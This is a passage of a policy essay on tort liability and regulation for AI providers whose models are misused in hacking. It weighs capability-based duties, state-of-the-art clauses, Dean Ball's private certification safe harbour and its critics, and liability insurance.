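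Stricter duties would strengthen this incentive, because each discovery could cost the company more. They could therefore slow the learning that is supposed to justify them. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem. Victims would have less use for evidence of carelessness, but evidence that the model caused their losses would become more valuable, giving companies more reason to avoid producing it.

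One reply is that a company can also use its research to prove that it was careful, and that under the objective test for negligence it has no excuse for failing to look. This reply is strongest for well-known dangers. If only one company has the model and expertise to discover a new danger, an outsider will struggle to prove that the company should have found it.

Legislatures could change the incentives by making ignorance more expensive than knowledge. Ramakrishnan suggests several possibilities:

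- A developer that wrongfully injures someone would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.
- It would pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
- After certain catastrophes, directors and officers would be personally liable if the company had not used such investigators.
- They could also be liable if the company had left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the catastrophe.

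The first two would suit ordinary hacking cases best. Suppose a provider expects to pay $2 million if it finds and discloses evidence of an attack on a hospital, and has a 20% chance of paying the same amount if it doesn't look. Not looking costs it $400,000 on average. To make looking cheaper, the law would have to raise the payment for an undisclosed attack above $10 million, five times the hospital's claim. These figures are invented, but they show why a small surcharge would not be enough when most victims never learn which model the attacker used.

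Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully correct the incentives. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do so properly. This seems right for dangers that only the developer can study. A company has less to lose by investigating if the law requires all its competitors to investigate too.

### Should capability matter more than age?

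Ramakrishnan's change of mind helps test whether providers' duties should depend on the industry's age. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and he called for regulation. He still considered the understanding of AI safety "nascent", but he thought the increased danger was enough to justify regulating an industry that had not matured.

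Age also matters because an older industry has usually tried more precautions and agreed on more of them, so a court can say more precisely what a careful company would have done. But these lessons quickly become available to everyone. A company that starts selling models in 2027 can read about the attacks of 2025 and copy safeguards that its competitors have publicly described.

Capability is harder to measure than age, partly because it depends on the software around the model. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of computing tasks, depending on that software. An automated system that kept improving the software used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It ran on 192 specialised chips for a week, which is beyond the means of most criminals but not of a state. A provider that tests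 its model with poor software could therefore wrongly conclude that the model needs few safeguards.

It is also hard to say exactly where dangerous capability begins. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws only in simple code. These models are likely to enable different amounts of harm, but no sharp boundary separates them. This favours treating capability as one factor in determining reasonable care, so that a provider has to do more as its model becomes more dangerous. A single threshold would give developers a reason to aim just below it.

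How much blocking and filtering a provider owes depends mostly on how much its model adds to what criminals can already do with models they can download. A hosted model that can do far more than open-weight models like K3.1 Pro needs the strongest safeguards, because an attacker who loses access to it has no equal substitute. If open-weight models catch up in six months, the same safeguards will protect fewer people, and the provider might reasonably move some of its staff to its next model.

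Under this measure, a provider could publish a powerful open-weight model and then cite it as a reason to weaken the safeguards on its hosted one. A court could close this loophole by refusing to count substitutes that the provider itself released.

A one-year-old company might sell a model that hacks better than anything a criminal can download, while a ten-year-old company sells one that criminals could easily replace with Kimi K3. If duties rose with age, the older company would have to take more care, even though its safeguards would protect hardly anyone. The newer company's safeguards could prevent attacks that would otherwise succeed, so it should have to take more care than the older one from its first day.

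## How could the law make duties rise over time?

If providers' duties should follow what their models can do, the law has to keep up with models that change every few months. No legislature can pass a new statute that often. It can instead write the change into the original law or leave later changes to somebody else, and there are six main ways to do this:

| Device | What makes the duty stricter | Who decides | How it can fail | Example |
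|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art clause | Someone develops a better precaution | The provider, then a regulator or court | Providers can't be sure what it requires | The EU's AI Act, under which model evaluations must reflect the state of the art |
| Capability threshold | A model shows a dangerous ability | Whoever designs and runs the test | The test misses the ability, or developers aim just below the line | The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill covering developers who should know their agent can hack |
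| Revenue or computing threshold | A company or model passes a set size | The legislature, in advance | Size stops being a good guide to danger | California's SB 53 |
| Dated steps | A date arrives | The legislature, in advance | The date is wrong, or the legislature postpones it | Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 |
| Periodic review | An agency finds the old criteria out of date | The agency | It reviews too rarely or listens mostly to industry | California's SB 813 |
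| Leaving it to courts | A victim sues and a court finds the old practice careless | Judges and juries | Few victims sue, and most cases settle | The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules |

A clause requiring state-of-the-art safeguards can cover ones that nobody had thought of when the law passed. But a provider may learn only in court that it should have adopted a filter that a competitor was using. Published standards reduce this uncertainty. Timm and colleagues call their minimal standard "Version 1.0" and plan to revise it as attacks and defences change. A court could then check which version was current on the day of an attack.

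Capability thresholds target the danger directly, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. The AI Agent Accountability Act avoids naming a test. 葉 reports that it would amend the main federal hacking law and let state attorneys general bring cases under it. Prosecutors and courts would then argue about what the developer should have known.

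Computing thresholds are easier to apply but soon go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that AI algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. On a cautious reading, developers would need a quarter as much computing each year to train an equally capable model. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2029, well below both the American and European thresholds. Ball also worries about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms whose models are no longer especially advanced. He would rather regulate the leading companies than individual models.

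Setting dates in advance is the most predictable way to raise duties, but the dates don't adjust to what happens in the meantime. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk systems. A date can also be used to delay rules. Ball's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have created a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations.

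California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must revise the criteria "regularly" to reflect new technology and emerging best practices, but the law gives no interval. The criteria concern the assessors' qualifications, so revising them could improve audits without requiring more of any AI provider. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, would have created both a minimum and an advanced safety standard for AI systems.

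The Trump administration would mostly leave these duties to the courts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But courts can raise a duty only when somebody sues. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) adds that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in expert investigations of what went wrong. Other companies then learn little about what to do differently.

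### Ball's proposal

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has also advised the White House on AI, wants private organisations to set the standard. His plan works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private standards bodies, which need technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards that require more than ordinary care.
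3. An AI developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
4. In return, the developer gains protection from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The body can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards. The protection also does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
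6. The commission regularly audits the bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that, for example, ignored violations.

Developers that do not join stay under ordinary tort law. The protection does not cover claims under statutes, such as consumer-protection laws, or harm from a company's own use of its models. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI over the July break-in.

Duties can rise under this plan because the private bodies can rewrite their standards without waiting for a legislature. Ball wants several bodies to compete, so that they can try different methods and keep costs down. He expects AI to help them write tests and monitor companies.

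He gives several reasons for taking misuse cases away from courts. People can't sue a phone company because a fraudster used its network, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to the economy. He also finds it hard to name a misuse that a developer could not foresee, since intelligence is involved in everything people do. Finally, he expects victims to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

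The phone comparison is weak for hosted models because they can carry out much of a break-in themselves. Ball's worry that judges and juries lack expertise is more persuasive, at least for technical choices between safeguards.

### Who bears the loss?

In the hospital case, an employee read the alert a week late, which was careless but perhaps not grossly negligent. If it was not, and the provider had been certified, the hospital would have no claim, although it never agreed to the arrangement and gained nothing in exchange for its right to sue.

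A reader raised this objection to an earlier essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In that essay, Ball suggested that AI companies and their customers could divide risks by contract, and that these contracts could include compensation for outsiders. The reader replied that contracts do not settle what a careless developer owes a stranger. The reader argued that somebody has to bear the loss, and that the developer is more to blame and better able to prevent it.

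Ball answers that his system aims to prevent harm before it happens. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the idea, similarly argues in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certification would leave less risk than the industry's usual standard. If so, outsiders as a group could gain while some lose. Suppose ordinary negligence law leads providers to stop six of 20 intrusions, and certification leads them to stop ten. Four more organisations escape an attack, but the other ten victims can no longer sue over ordinary carelessness.

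Ball also argues that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people. He reports that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the US vaccine injury compensation scheme. This is a good argument for a compensation scheme, but his outline for AI does not include one, so the hospital would get nothing instead of about half of $7 million.

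Ball suggests two ways to soften the protection. It could apply only to smaller losses, such as property damage below $500 million, but the hospital would still have no claim. Or a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. That would be much fairer to the hospital, which could use the unread alert as evidence. He accepts that some companies might then decline to join.

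### Would the standards fall instead of rise?

In Ball's plan, developers choose who certifies them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities shopped for favourable ratings and so put pressure on the agencies to be lenient. He argues that protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the protection, even when other measures would cheaply reduce risk.

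Ball anticipates a race to the bottom among certifying bodies. Under his proposal, if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a lenient body. He also suggests limits on staff from the AI industry and requiring staff to sell their financial interests in it.

Weil replies that the commission would need enough expertise to check the private bodies' judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have less need of them. The commission might also hesitate to use Ball's penalty, because if one body had certified most of the leading providers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once. The hospital's ability to sue would depend largely on whether revocation also removed protection for past attacks.

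Independence is difficult for investigators even without a safe harbour. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. An investigator that needs such help is poorly placed to quarrel with the company providing it, though this does not show that METR was lenient.

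Audits can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which required audits that appear to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

### Bessent's case against a shield

Bessent objects to liability exemptions altogether. In September 2026 he told CNBC that AI companies were warning of a possible catastrophe while asking the government to take over the liability. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*) and added that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

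Bessent was answering AI companies, which according to Uren had asked for liability shields or for exemptions from competition law to coordinate on safety. Ball's plan differs from a simple exemption because a company has to earn its protection and can lose it. The plan also would not protect a company in Bessent's main example, the Hugging Face break-in. But his argument about incentives still applies to misuse, because a certified provider would save nothing in damages by taking a precaution that its certifier had not thought of.

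Even without a liability shield, lawsuits may not be enough. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The administration has also gone beyond lawsuits. According to Stanciuc, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on October 9 to report incidents and repair any harm.

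Legislators have mostly kept the proposal for verifiers but dropped the strong legal protection that certification would have given developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in cases of personal injury or property damage unless they had intentionally done wrong, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Both California's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed an earlier version, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Under the final law, audits are voluntary and count as relevant evidence in court, but they do not decide the case. Connecticut has approved a pilot scheme under which certification will likewise help companies in court without fully protecting them, Weil reports. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

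At the other extreme, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### What could insurers add?

Weil would make AI developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers check their safety. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier may lose only its reputation. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which fire insurers backed from 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that could burn down the buildings they insured.

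Insurance could also raise standards over time. Commercial policies usually last one year, and Weil would have insurers reassess a developer when it trains a major new model, publishes model weights or finds unexpected abilities. So an insurer could require better identity checks at the next renewal without any change in the law.

But liability insurance cannot make up for a missing duty, because it pays only what the developer legally owes. If the hospital cannot prove negligence, or a court treats its loss as purely economic, the insurer owes nothing and has little reason to demand better safeguards against such attacks. Weil also accepts that a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would not reflect that risk properly.

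Insurers currently differ on whether to cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers cover security failures caused by AI. But Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks as losses mount, while specialist insurers and start-ups try to cover them. Trout works for a company in this new market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

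The hospital might have its own cyber insurance, though *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) advises organisations to check whether their policies exclude or limit losses from AI-driven attacks. An insurer that paid the hospital could usually sue the provider in the hospital's place, and would have more money and expertise for the case. Ball's safe harbour would block that claim too.

Dattani proposes a mutual insurer owned jointly by the AI companies. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each company would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards, although the members might agree to be lenient with one another.

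### One duty written in three ways

Suppose a legislature wants providers to verify people who use strong hacking abilities. In 2026 it considers three drafts:

- Fixed rule: "A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must check a customer's passport or driving licence before allowing penetration testing."
- State-of-the-art clause: "A provider must verify users of strong cyber capabilities by the best methods reasonably available."
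- Capability trigger: "If a model completes the official simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts, its provider must verify each user's identity and purpose."

A large company releases a model that meets the test. Three years later, a firm with 15 employees and $8 million in revenue offers an equally capable hosted model:

| Draft | Large company in 2026 | Small firm in 2029 |
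|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Check a passport or driving licence | Nothing |
| State-of-the-art clause | Use the best practical checks of 2026 | Use the best practical checks of 2029, if its model still counts as "strong" |
| Capability trigger | Verify identity and purpose | The same |

The fixed rule exempts the small firm even though its customers could do just as much damage. The legislature could remove the revenue limit, but the firm would then have to check passports in 2029 even if forgeries had made those checks nearly useless.

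The state-of-the-art clause would let the required method improve over time. If a shared verification service had made thorough checks cheap by 2029, the small firm would have to use it. But the firm might argue that its model was no longer "strong", because the best models of 2029 could do far more. The legislature would have to specify whether "strong" is judged by comparison with other models or by the harm a model can do.

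On paper, the capability trigger treats equally capable models alike, but ten attempts are a small sample, so two such models could get different results. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed fewer than three times in about 38% of tests, and the duty would then not apply. If one success were enough to trigger the duty, this would happen in only about 3% of tests, but a model with a 10% success rate would trigger the duty in about 65% of them.

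Checking the small firm's customers might protect few victims, because anyone can instead download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that already reached this level in AISI's tests. The small firm could not verify later users at all if it published its own weights, so it would have to remove the ability before release or keep the model hosted.

A better draft would combine the devices, using a capability test to determine which hosted models the duty covers and a state-of-the-art clause to determine how thoroughly their providers must verify users. An agency would review the test every year and could lift the duty for abilities that freely available models already provide. The small firm would then have to verify its users in 2029 only if its model still gave attackers abilities they could not get from a freely available one.
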